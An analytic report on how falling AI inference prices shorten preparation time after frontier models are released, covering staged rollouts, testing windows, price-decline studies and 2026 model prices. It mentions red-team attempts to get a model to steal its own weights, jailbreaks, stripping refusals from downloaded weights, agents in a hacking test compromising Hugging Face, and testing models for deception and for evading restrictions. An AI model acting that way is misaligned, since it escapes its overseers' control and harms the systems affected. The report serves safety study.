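# Falling AI Prices and the Time Left for Safety Evaluation Before Broad Access

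## How a new AI model reaches the public, and where the time for testing lies

A large AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts during training until the model can write, program and reason usefully. Safety evaluation means finding out what harm such a model could cause or help people cause, and whether its safeguards work. Some of this happens before the model goes on sale and some afterwards. The time available depends on how fast the model, or others like it, spreads from a few users to many. A frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date, often starts out expensive or open only to chosen organisations. Within months, its developer or a competitor usually sells a similarly capable model for much less, and another company may publish a comparable one that anyone can download.

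### One model's path from training to the public

Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, went through most of the stages open to a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and safeguards, describes the early stages. During training, the company saved copies of the unfinished model and tested them. The signs suggested such a large jump in ability that Anthropic took a new step. For 24 hours, it kept the first usable version out of its staff's coding agents, the programs in which a model carries out tasks on a computer by itself. During that time, a small team ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. For example, security specialists tried to persuade the model to steal its own weights, and the team replayed a week of real coding requests from inside the company to see how the model handled them.

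The team recommended going ahead, and the model entered internal use on 24 February. Anthropic later gave the exercise a mixed assessment. It found that the one-day limit had steered people towards blatant failures and that the checks had not tested the model hard enough on long tasks. The most worrying behaviour was discovered only afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring.

Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own tests showed that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and exploit them without human help, which is as useful to attackers as to defenders. On 7 April the company therefore chose a restricted release, also called a limited preview, in which only organisations approved by the developer or a government can use a model. The approved organisations maintain important software,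 and the terms allowed them to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity.

Broad access, in which any paying or free user can have a model without individual approval, came nine weeks later, on 9 June, with a new model of the same class. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two are one set of weights in two configurations. Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards, which are measures that block misuse of a deployed model. Safeguards include refusals trained into the model, monitoring, account bans and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. In Fable 5, the classifiers send most questions about hacking or biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 goes to approved partners with some of those blocks lifted. This is an example of trusted access, a tier in which verified users get capabilities that the developer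 blocks for everyone else. Widening access in steps like these, from a few approved users to the public, is called a staged rollout.

Anthropic priced both versions at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. On 24 July it also released Claude Opus 5, the new version of a cheaper line of models sold alongside Fable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes the model as coming close to Fable 5 at half the price, but remaining behind Mythos 5 in biology research and well behind it in turning software flaws into working attacks. Most of the ability therefore became cheaper, but this mostly excluded the part that had prompted the restricted release.

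The last stage is the release of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that this is not fully open source, because developers who publish weights generally withhold the recipe for the training data. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of its model Kimi K3 on 27 July, and TechInformed later confirmed the release. Kimi K3 ranked above the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June in a public ranking of text answers, but it was far behind the best closed models at writing working attacks on software. The open-weight lag measures, in months, how much earlier a closed model reached the level of today's best open-weight model. CAISI, a US government testing centre, makes the comparison needed for this measure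 when it matches an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with an earlier closed model of similar overall ability.

A developer can withdraw access to a closed model. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 within days of its launch and, according to the newsletter roo (2026), restored it 19 days later. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, and anyone who has them can remove the trained refusals and run the model without a classifier or monitor.

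Other models move through the stages at a different pace. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some frontier training for two weeks after agents in one of its hacking tests compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and it delayed parts of the release of its new model, Astra, while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI also added an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as intended, before internal use, and the result could block that use. This check is a small version of an evidence gate, a rule that access may widen only after someone has produced specified evidence of safety.

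### What safety evaluation looks for

Part of safety testing measures dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model could do for a determined user if it had no safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve AI companies. The threats they most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. Most of the policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must add protections before it goes further. Testers want a version of the model without safeguards for these measurements, because refusals would hide what it can do. The methods range from automated question sets to uplift trials, which compare how well people do a risky task with and without an AI model.

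To test the safeguards, by contrast, developers need the finished product with every protection switched on, and testers who behave like attackers. These testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging requests to get past a model's safeguards. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which opens up a range of forbidden requests instead of one. Developers assign this work to their own staff and hired specialists, and pay rewards to outsiders who find weaknesses. In its Fable 5 announcement, Anthropic acknowledges that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Testers can't attack the classifiers until the classifiers exist, so much of this testing happens close to the release date.

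Evaluators also test whether the model itself behaves harmfully by deceiving its users, exceeding its instructions or working around restrictions when no one has asked it to. OpenAI treats misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model as separate routes to harm, and notes that a model can take unauthorised actions inside the company during development as well as after release. This kind of harm can therefore begin before broad access. It is also hard to test for, because the worst failures are rare and tend to occur in long, realistic tasks, and because a model may detect that it is being tested.

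According to METR, company policies typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and again after it.

### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the testing. They have the weights, the version without safeguards and the logs of internal use, and they know the planned release date. Outside testers usually depend on developers for all of this.

METR is an American non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, including AI research. It also proposed company safety policies in 2023. It checked Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5's ability to do AI research. Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in studying deception and related behaviour by models. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* lists Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute among Astra's outside testers.

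The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, has the widest remit of the four. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it tested hacking ability, the strength of the safeguards and the model's own conduct. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US Department of Commerce. CAISI also evaluates Chinese open-weight models, sometimes in the same month they are released, as it did with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

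### How developers sell models, and why price matters to safety

Software developers and businesses mostly pay for AI models by the token, a unit of text that is usually a short word or part of one. Companies charge one price per million input tokens, the text a customer sends, and a higher price per million output tokens, the text the model writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* counts an average web page as about 2,500 tokens, so a million input tokens cover about 400 pages. In November 2026, the company's flagship model, Claude Fable 5.2, cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

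The smaller models cost less than the flagship, Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much, Claude Sonnet 5.5 a quarter as much, and Claude Haiku 5.5, intended for simple work in bulk, one eightieth as much. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists similar price tiers, with GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Sol at a quarter of that. Customers who repeatedly send the same long document or instructions pay less for the repeated part, called cached input. On Fable 5.2, cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8. Both companies also halve the price for jobs that can wait.

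Most individuals never see these figures. Some pay a fixed subscription fee for a set allowance of use, which OpenAI meters with five-hour and weekly limits. Others use a free tier, which typically has tighter limits and a smaller model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists only paid plans for the flagship model.

The cost of a task depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price per token, and some models use far more tokens than others on the same task. Fortune (2026) reported complaints from business customers that Fable 5 ran through their budgets for this reason. Flagship prices also do not show how cheap a given ability has become. Opus 5 cost the same per token as the model it replaced, but its release halved the token price of performance close to Fable 5's. The fixed-capability price, which is the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given level of performance on a given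 date, reflects this drop.

Price matters for safety because it limits how many people can use a capability and how many attempts each can afford. Anthropic's price page gives the example of a coding session that uses 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens. Excluding a small charge for running time, the session costs $1.00 on Fable 5.2, $0.50 on Opus 5.5 and a little over one cent on Haiku 5.5. A budget of $1,000 pays for 1,000 such sessions on Fable, the flagship, or 80,000 on Haiku, the smallest model. Haiku is much weaker than Fable, but the concern arises when a model at Haiku's price can do what previously only a flagship could.

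Repetition matters because many harmful tasks need to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose a jailbreak or an attack works once in a thousand tries. At $10 a try, $1,000 buys 100 tries and about a 10% chance of success. At $1 a try, it buys 1,000 tries and about a 63% chance. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer that notices a string of failures can ban the account long before the thousandth try. With a downloaded model, no developer is watching, and the only limit is the cost of the hardware. Lower prices also let testers and defenders afford more attempts.

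### The testing window and preparation time

The testing window and preparation time are easy to confuse. The testing window is the time outside testers have with a model before its broad release, when people can still change or delay that particular product. Preparation time runs from a capability's first appearance in a restricted or closed model until it is available cheaply or without safeguards. During this time others can act too. For example, software companies can repair flaws, and governments can decide what to do about an ability that will soon be common.

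The two don't have to change together. The table compares two invented cases, counting days from the first event in each. In the first, a developer sells a new model straight to the public. In the second, the developer starts with a restricted release and later sells a second model of the same class.

| Event | Straight to the public | Restricted release first |
|---|---|---|
| Capability first appears in a closed or restricted model | day 40 | day 0 |
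| Outside testers receive the model meant for the public | day 0 | day 80 |
| Broad release, at a high price and with safeguards | day 40 | day 90 |
| Cheap or unprotected equivalent appears | day 130 | day 200 |
| **Testing window** | **40 days** | **10 days** |
| **Preparation time** | **90 days** | **200 days** |

With the restricted release, testers have a quarter of the time, but the world has more than twice as long to prepare. The ten days are less of a problem than they seem if the testers already know the earlier model, though the safeguards may be entirely new to them. The Mythos-class models followed roughly this pattern. The capability was known from 7 April, Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and Anthropic writes that UK AISI had a "brief initial testing window" to attack its safeguards. The opposite can also happen, when a careful developer gives testers several months but a rival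 publishes the weights of a comparable model a few weeks after the launch.

Preparation time is also measured for each capability, not each model, so one model can start several preparation periods. Mythos Preview started one for everyday programming that lasted about fifteen weeks, until Opus 5 arrived, if half of Fable 5's price counts as cheap. The period it started for turning software flaws into working attacks had not ended when Opus 5 and Kimi K3 came out.

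## How fast the price of a given ability falls

Preparation time ends when a capability becomes cheap or available without safeguards, so its length depends partly on how fast prices fall. Published estimates of the annual drop in the price of a given ability range from about 40% to 900-fold. Much of the difference comes from what each researcher chose to measure.

### Finding the cheapest model that reaches a score

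Researchers usually measure the decline by choosing a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. They go through models in order of release and keep each one that reaches the score at a lower price than any earlier model that did. They then plot these record-low prices on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold drop covers the same distance, so a steady percentage decline is a straight line. The slope of the best-fitting line gives the annual rate.

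Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, used this method in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). "LLM" stands for large language model, and "inference" means running a model after training. One benchmark was GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of March 2023, answered 33% of the questions correctly and cost $37.50 per million tokens, averaged over three input tokens for every output token. The price of getting at least that score fell to $15 by November 2023, $6 by late February 2024, 50 cents a week later, and 12 cents by December 2024. The line fitted to these prices falls 40-fold a year. The first and last prices alone give a slower rate, about 26-fold a year, because the fitted line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below the last one.

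Across six benchmarks and a range of scores, Epoch found that the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The 900-fold figure is for a higher score on the same science exam and rests on four models, the minimum Epoch accepted for a trend line. Those models came out between May and December 2024, and their prices fell from $7.50 to 12 cents in seven months, a pace of roughly 900-fold over a full year. The fastest declines all began after January 2024, and Epoch doubted whether they would last.

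### Turning a rate into a date

If a price starts at *P*₀ and falls by a factor *r* every year, then after *t* years it is

*P*(*t*) = *P*₀ / *r*^*t*

If the price falls by a factor of *r* each year, it halves every ln 2 / ln *r* years, which is about five months if *r* is 5 and about 3.6 months if *r* is 10. It falls from *P*₀ to a target *P*\* in ln(*P*₀/*P*\*) / ln *r* years.

Epoch AI's newsletter essay *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) estimates "very roughly" that the price of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold each year. In its example, the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model perfectly needs $50,000 to do it. With a 10-fold annual fall, the job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. With a 5-fold fall, it still costs $2,000 after two years and takes another ten months to reach $500.

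Because the formula uses the logarithm of the starting price, a high launch price adds little time. Doubling *P*₀ delays reaching any target price by one halving time. At the 10-fold rate, if the job in the example had cost $100,000 at first, its price would have reached $500 less than four months later.

### Cost per token and cost per finished task

The cost of a finished task includes the tokens spent on failed attempts, which token prices alone don't reflect. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, one success costs *c*/*p* on average, provided the buyer can recognise a success. A model that costs 10 cents an attempt but succeeds once in fifty tries therefore costs $5 per success, more than the $2 for a model that costs $1 an attempt and succeeds half the time. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) builds a framework around this kind of measure and tracks how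 new models reduced the lowest available cost.

The difference between token prices and the cost of completing a task became more important with reasoning models, because customers also pay for the long chain of intermediate steps these models write before they answer. Epoch left reasoning models out of its 2025 study because their token prices would have been misleading. For six of its trends, it also checked the cost of complete benchmark runs and found declines broadly similar to those in token prices. Where the two differed most, the cost of a run fell 200-fold a year and the token price 400-fold.

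The price per token can rise even as the cost of a given ability falls. Epoch's February essay compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get about 27% of the problems right. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Each token from the newer model cost nearly three times as much, but the whole run cost about a third as much.

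### What the measurements show

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of whole benchmark runs. They multiplied archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark. They then excluded every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted a line to the logarithm of cost, adjusting for score. The cost of a given result fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a mathematics competition test, which they summarize as 5- to 10-fold. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix faults in real software, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but it came from only 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise in cost.

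A newer study, Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, found a slightly faster decline. On five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, it found that the cost of a given score had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that at that rate a $50,000 car would cost $296 two years later. They also note that in January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question, and that less than 18 months later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for a small fraction of a cent. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts that drop at roughly 725-fold. This is more than 80-fold a year, much faster than the average.

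Studies of the market as a whole find slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) matched 21,024 posted prices to an ability scale built from 64 benchmarks. It estimated that the price per token for models of constant ability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. All of the decline came in 2025. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found a fall of about 70% a year, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models.

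Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models into price classes and tracked each class separately, using 62 prices from 2020 to 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years among economy models, 1.55 years in the middle class and 3.59 years among flagships. The fitted line explains only 19% of the variation in economy prices and 3% in flagship prices, so flagships show hardly any trend. Du's classes depend on price and market position, and their borders are loose: GPT-4 at $30 is both an example of a flagship and the start of the middle-class series. When a flagship becomes cheap, it leaves its class and a more capable, expensive successor replaces it, so flagship prices can stay level while the price of last year's flagship performance falls sharply.

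The table converts these estimates to a common form.

| Study | What it follows | Annual fall | Halving time | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest tokens at GPT-4's science score | 40-fold | 2.3 months | 7.5 months |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score | 13-fold | 3.2 months | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a given score | 5- to 10-fold | 3.6 to 5.2 months | 12 to 17 months |
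| Zhang and colleagues | Token price at constant quality | 3.3-fold (70%) | 7 months | 23 months |
| Du | Token price of economy models | 1.9-fold | 13 months | 3.7 years |
| Zhu | Token price at constant ability | 1.7-fold (40%) | 16 months | 4.5 years |

Studies of the cheapest model are more relevant to preparation time, because someone who wants to misuse an ability can pick the cheapest model that has it, while a market average includes many models that are worse value. This doesn't fully settle the disagreement, because Zhu also tracked the lowest price among the more capable models, and it fell by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the minimum ability required. Part of the gap may arise because Zhu measures the price per token and Roodman measures the price per answer, and newer models can need fewer tokens per answer. Zhu's figures for cost per task can't be used to test this, because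 they cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's data.

The market studies also show that prices fall mainly through the release of new models, which offer more ability at a similar price or the same ability for less. Companies rarely change the price of a model that is already on sale. In the OpenRouter data of Zhang and colleagues, the posted price of a closed model changed in fewer than 5% of months. Two months in 2025, February and September, account for half of the total movement in Zhu's index. An annual rate is therefore an average over sudden steps, and a single step is a poor basis for predicting the next year. For instance, Anthropic's release of Opus 5 halved the token price of performance close to Fable 5's in 45 days. If that pace continued for a year, the price would fall more than 250-fold.

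The cheap version of an ability usually comes in a different model, with its own weights and safeguards. Testing the expensive model can provide warning that the ability exists, but it can't show whether the cheap model's refusals and classifiers work.

### The rising cost of the newest abilities

While old abilities became cheaper, the best available performance became more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can occur at once. If a given amount of computation becomes 10 times cheaper, but a slightly better score requires 100 times as much of it, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the progress over time came with higher spending per run.

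If this pattern continued, it would lengthen preparation time. Suppose the cost of record performance triples each year, while the price of any fixed ability falls 10-fold a year. Each year's new ability then starts out three times as expensive as the previous year's, so it takes ln 3 / ln 10 years, or nearly six months, longer to fall within a given budget.

The effect may not be so large. The same researchers found that prices fell fastest for the highest band of GPQA scores, at 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. A new ability may therefore start out more expensive but also get cheaper more quickly. Launch prices also don't always rise. Fable 5, for example, was cheaper per token than Mythos Preview.

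Evaluators have to pay for the newest models too. Gundlach and colleagues found that the typical cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose even as the price of a given level of ability fell, and running SWE-bench Verified on some models cost thousands of dollars. Falling prices make it cheaper to repeat an old test at an old level of ability, but they do little to help a small research group test a new frontier model.

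### Why prices fall

Gundlach and colleagues split the price decline into factors that multiply together. They started with open-weight models, which any hosting company can offer, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of running them. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year among open-weight models and 5.3-fold among all models, a difference they attribute to shrinking profit margins on other models. After they removed the effect of cheaper chips, a factor of about 3.2 remained on GPQA Diamond and 3.3 on the mathematics test. They call this remainder algorithmic progress, a label that covers several kinds of improvement.

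Smaller models are one reason prices fall. The computation needed for each token grows with the number of parameters the model uses to produce it. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the answers and written reasoning of a large one, and the small model then does much of the same work for less. Another technique, mixture of experts, divides a model into parts and uses only some of them for each token. According to Du, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, which cuts the computation 18-fold.

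Models also learn to reason more briefly, which lowers the cost of a task even when the price per token stays the same. The FrontierMath comparison shows how much this can save, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially less wordy between two versions of Sonnet.

Better software for serving models to customers reduces the cost of each token. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, which is faster than having the large model write them one by one. Other methods handle many customers' requests at once on the same chip, or store intermediate results so that the model does not have to process the same text again.

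Chips contribute less to the fall in price than one might expect. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the hardware cost of a given amount of computation falls by 30% a year, a factor of about 1.4. Du used a different breakdown and found that chips contributed almost nothing.

Researchers disagree about how much competition contributes to falling prices. Du places a turning point in May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o far below GPT-4's price and DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14 per million input tokens. Early in 2025, DeepSeek offered a reasoning model, R1, at $0.55, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. In an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues argued that competition and other non-technical causes probably explain much of the most extreme declines, those of 100-fold or more a year. Epoch's 2025 study had found no clear evidence that falling margins were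 responsible.

Any price forecast depends on whether prices are falling because of a price war or technical improvements. A price war ends when prices reach costs, whereas technical improvements can continue. The cause also affects who benefits. A price cut by OpenAI or Anthropic makes a model cheaper to use under that company's safeguards. Better chips and serving software also lower costs for people who run a downloaded model on their own hardware, where nobody monitors them.

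### What the price figures can't establish

Contamination occurs when a developer trains a model on a benchmark's questions, whether by accident or to get a good score. It makes prices seem to fall faster than they do, because a cheap new model can reach the chosen score without having the ability it is supposed to represent. Zhu looked for signs of contamination in ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Nine could be tested, and six of those showed a pattern consistent with it. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it slowed the estimated price decline from about 40% to 29% a year, and under another statistical treatment from 59% to 32%. The price index is more sensitive than the ranking because it also depends on how much better one model is than another. Epoch's own newsletter now calls the group's 2025 figures "unusually vulnerable" to contamination.

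Epoch AI's essay observes that heavily distilled models tend to fail more easily on unfamiliar kinds of task and to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also suggests that a model below a certain size may be unable to work well as a general agent, however good the model it was distilled from. If so, the price of long, independent work will fall more slowly than the price of exam answers. That would be somewhat reassuring about hacking, which requires an agent to deal with systems it has never seen, but less reassuring about simple requests for information.

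Posted prices can also differ from what people pay. Zhu describes a model released with a discounted launch price from its developer, a different price recorded by an aggregator, and others from resellers. Large customers also negotiate discounts that are rarely public, so they would pay less than the listed price. Gundlach and colleagues excluded prices of zero from their data as probable promotions, and saw some prices rise when cheap hosting companies stopped offering older models. Economists have good reason to exclude temporary offers, but these offers matter for safety while they last because someone planning misuse can use them too.

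It is unclear whether any of these figures apply to dangerous capabilities. Epoch's two studies and that of Gundlach and colleagues measure the price of performance on exam questions, mathematics problems, programming tasks, chatbot comparisons and games, but not the price of a working attack on a computer network or useful help with a pathogen. GPQA Diamond includes biology, but choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work. SWE-bench Verified is the closest to hacking because it requires a model to understand and change real software, but the evidence of a price decline is weakest for this benchmark.

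Dangerous abilities may become cheap later than general ones. In summer 2026, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 both lagged much further behind the best models in writing working attacks than in general ability. Two models are too few to establish a rule, and a developer that trained a cheap model specifically for hacking could close the gap quickly. To measure the price of an attack directly, researchers could apply the same method to a realistic hacking task, recording each month the lowest cost at which any available model reaches a chosen level of success. Without such data, a 5- to 13-fold annual decline is a reasonable estimate for general ability but only a rough guide to the price of an attack.

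## The price cuts of 2026 and the models they made affordable

The price of a given ability falls in steps, and many of those steps came between April and November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI released several models in that period that nearly matched an expensive predecessor at a much lower price. OpenAI also cut the prices of models already on sale. The table lists the main steps, in dollars per million tokens. Woolf (2026) collected most of the steps up to October in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, and Willison (2026) recorded the November prices in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*.

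| Date | Model or change | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | over $20 | over $100 | – |
| April | DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.0028 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $1.00 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol (restricted at first) | $5 | $30 | $0.50 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna (restricted at first) | $1 | $6 | $0.10 |
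| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 | $10 | $0.20 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | $0.50 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, price cut | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, three-month price cut | $4 | $20 | $0.40 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $0.25 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $1.00 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.20 |
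| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.10 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $0.40 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.10 |

The Mythos Preview figures follow from Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 cost less than half as much. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July in three sizes, which were, from largest to smallest, Sol, Terra and Luna. On 30 July it also cut Terra's price by 20%.

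### How soon a cheaper model followed

OpenAI released its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September and GPT-6.1 Sol 26 days later. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, the newer model nearly matches Astra in programming, computer use and professional work, at a fifth of the price. Anthropic followed Fable 5 with Opus 5 after 45 days, at half the price, and Fable 5.1 with Opus 5.5 after 21 days, at 40% of the price. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together, with Sol priced at a quarter as much per token. In OpenAI's results, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), Sol came within half a point of Astra on the programming test FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost.

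The shorter gaps partly reflect smaller upgrades. Fable 5.1 improved on a model that had been on sale since June, so much of what Opus 5.5 made cheaper was already more than three months old. Counting from Fable 5's release, the token price of roughly that level of general ability fell to 50% of its starting point in 45 days, 40% in 105 days and 20% in 112 days, when GPT-6.1 Sol came out. The last step is only approximate, because it combines two comparisons from different months. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* put GPT-5.6 Sol one point below Fable 5 on an index of general ability, and GPT-6.1 Sol later scored five points above GPT-5.6 Sol on the same index.

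OpenAI had only 26 days to learn from the public use of Astra, its flagship, and apply those lessons before it released a model it considered nearly as capable and sold for a fifth of the price.

Input and output token prices also don't reflect all of the savings. A coding agent resends the whole conversation at every step, so most of the tokens it uses are cached input. Fable 5.1 has the same input and output prices as Fable 5, but its price for cached input is 75% lower. Woolf puts cached input at 96% to 99% of an agent's token spending, and concludes that the lower price made the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use.

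Anthropic's own figures imply a smaller saving. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, typical work costs about 40% less than on Opus 5, after a 20% cut in input and output prices and a 60% cut for cached input. If cached input makes up a share *s* of the bill, the saving from these cuts is

0.2(1 − *s*) + 0.6*s*

This equals 0.4 when *s* is one half. The true share must be lower because Opus 5.5 also uses fewer tokens per task, which accounts for some of the 40%. Fable 5.1 would therefore have saved at most about 38% on the same mix of work. Woolf's estimate may still hold for very long coding sessions.

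### What "nearly matches" leaves out

OpenAI's claim for GPT-6.1 Sol is well supported for ordinary work. In *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), Artificial Analysis scored the model one point below Astra on its index of general ability, at $0.72 per task compared with $3.26 for Astra. On a separate coding index, one setting of GPT-6.1 Sol scored a point higher than Astra for less than 15% of the cost.

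Results on a single test can be misleading, however. When OpenAI cut Luna's price in July, it reported that Luna, the smallest model in its family, beat Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at nearly 99% lower cost. That result doesn't show that Luna could match Fable 5 on everything else, and the two differ most in some of the abilities that worry safety researchers.

Anthropic found that Opus 5 identified software flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but scored far lower at exploiting them. On one test of ordinary programming, Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score at half the cost per task. Anthropic had avoided training Opus 5 on hacking tasks, but the model's ability to hack still improved substantially because its general ability did. Leaving out such training therefore appears to delay the spread of the ability to exploit flaws more than the ability to find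 them.

OpenAI has published more detailed numbers. Its Preparedness Framework, which determines the safeguards a model needs, has two levels for dangerous hacking ability. A model rated High "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model rated Critical can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and invent attacks that use them, all without human direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna High and Astra Critical, making Astra the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The table combines the system card's results with several scores that Willison collected at Astra's launch.

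| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input / output price in late September | $10 / $50 | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| Exploiting older, known flaws (ExploitBench) | 100% | 78.5% | 81.7% | 43.4% |
| Exploiting flaws disclosed in June to August 2026 | 31.5% | – | 5.5% | 0% |
| Building working exploits (ExploitGym) | 42.4% | 30.3% | 22.1% | 11.6% |
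| Finding flaws in browser software (SEC-Bench Pro) | 85.4% | 79.1% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
| Defeating security barriers (Sandbox Bench) | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

GPT-6 Sol reached about 80% of Astra's score on older flaws but about a sixth of it on recent ones. OpenAI suspects that contamination inflates scores on the older test. A benchmark of old flaws can therefore make a cheap model look much closer to the flagship than it is on new targets, which matter more to a real attacker.

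Lower prices make up for some of this weakness, because the cost of a success depends on both the price of an attempt and the chance that it works. The following comparisons assume that every model uses the same number of tokens per attempt. GPT-6 Sol costs a fifth as much as Astra per attempt, but Astra succeeds nearly six times as often on the recent flaws, so each success there costs about 15% more with Sol. On ExploitGym, a success with Sol costs 38% as much as one with Astra, and a success with GPT-6 Luna costs about 4% as much, although Luna exploited none of the recent flaws. These averages combine easy and hard targets. The cheaper models probably succeed on the easier ones, so an attacker who needs to break into one particular system may fail with Luna no matter how many attempts they make.

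In biology, the same OpenAI tests show no consistent gap between the two models. The company uses four tests as indicators of Critical biological ability, including one on predicting how changes to a virus's outer shell affect it. GPT-6 Sol scored slightly higher than Astra on two of them and lower on the other two, and neither model reached any of the thresholds. The results show that a gap in hacking can't be assumed to extend to other dangers, but the tests are narrow prediction tasks and don't measure how much either model would help someone in a laboratory.

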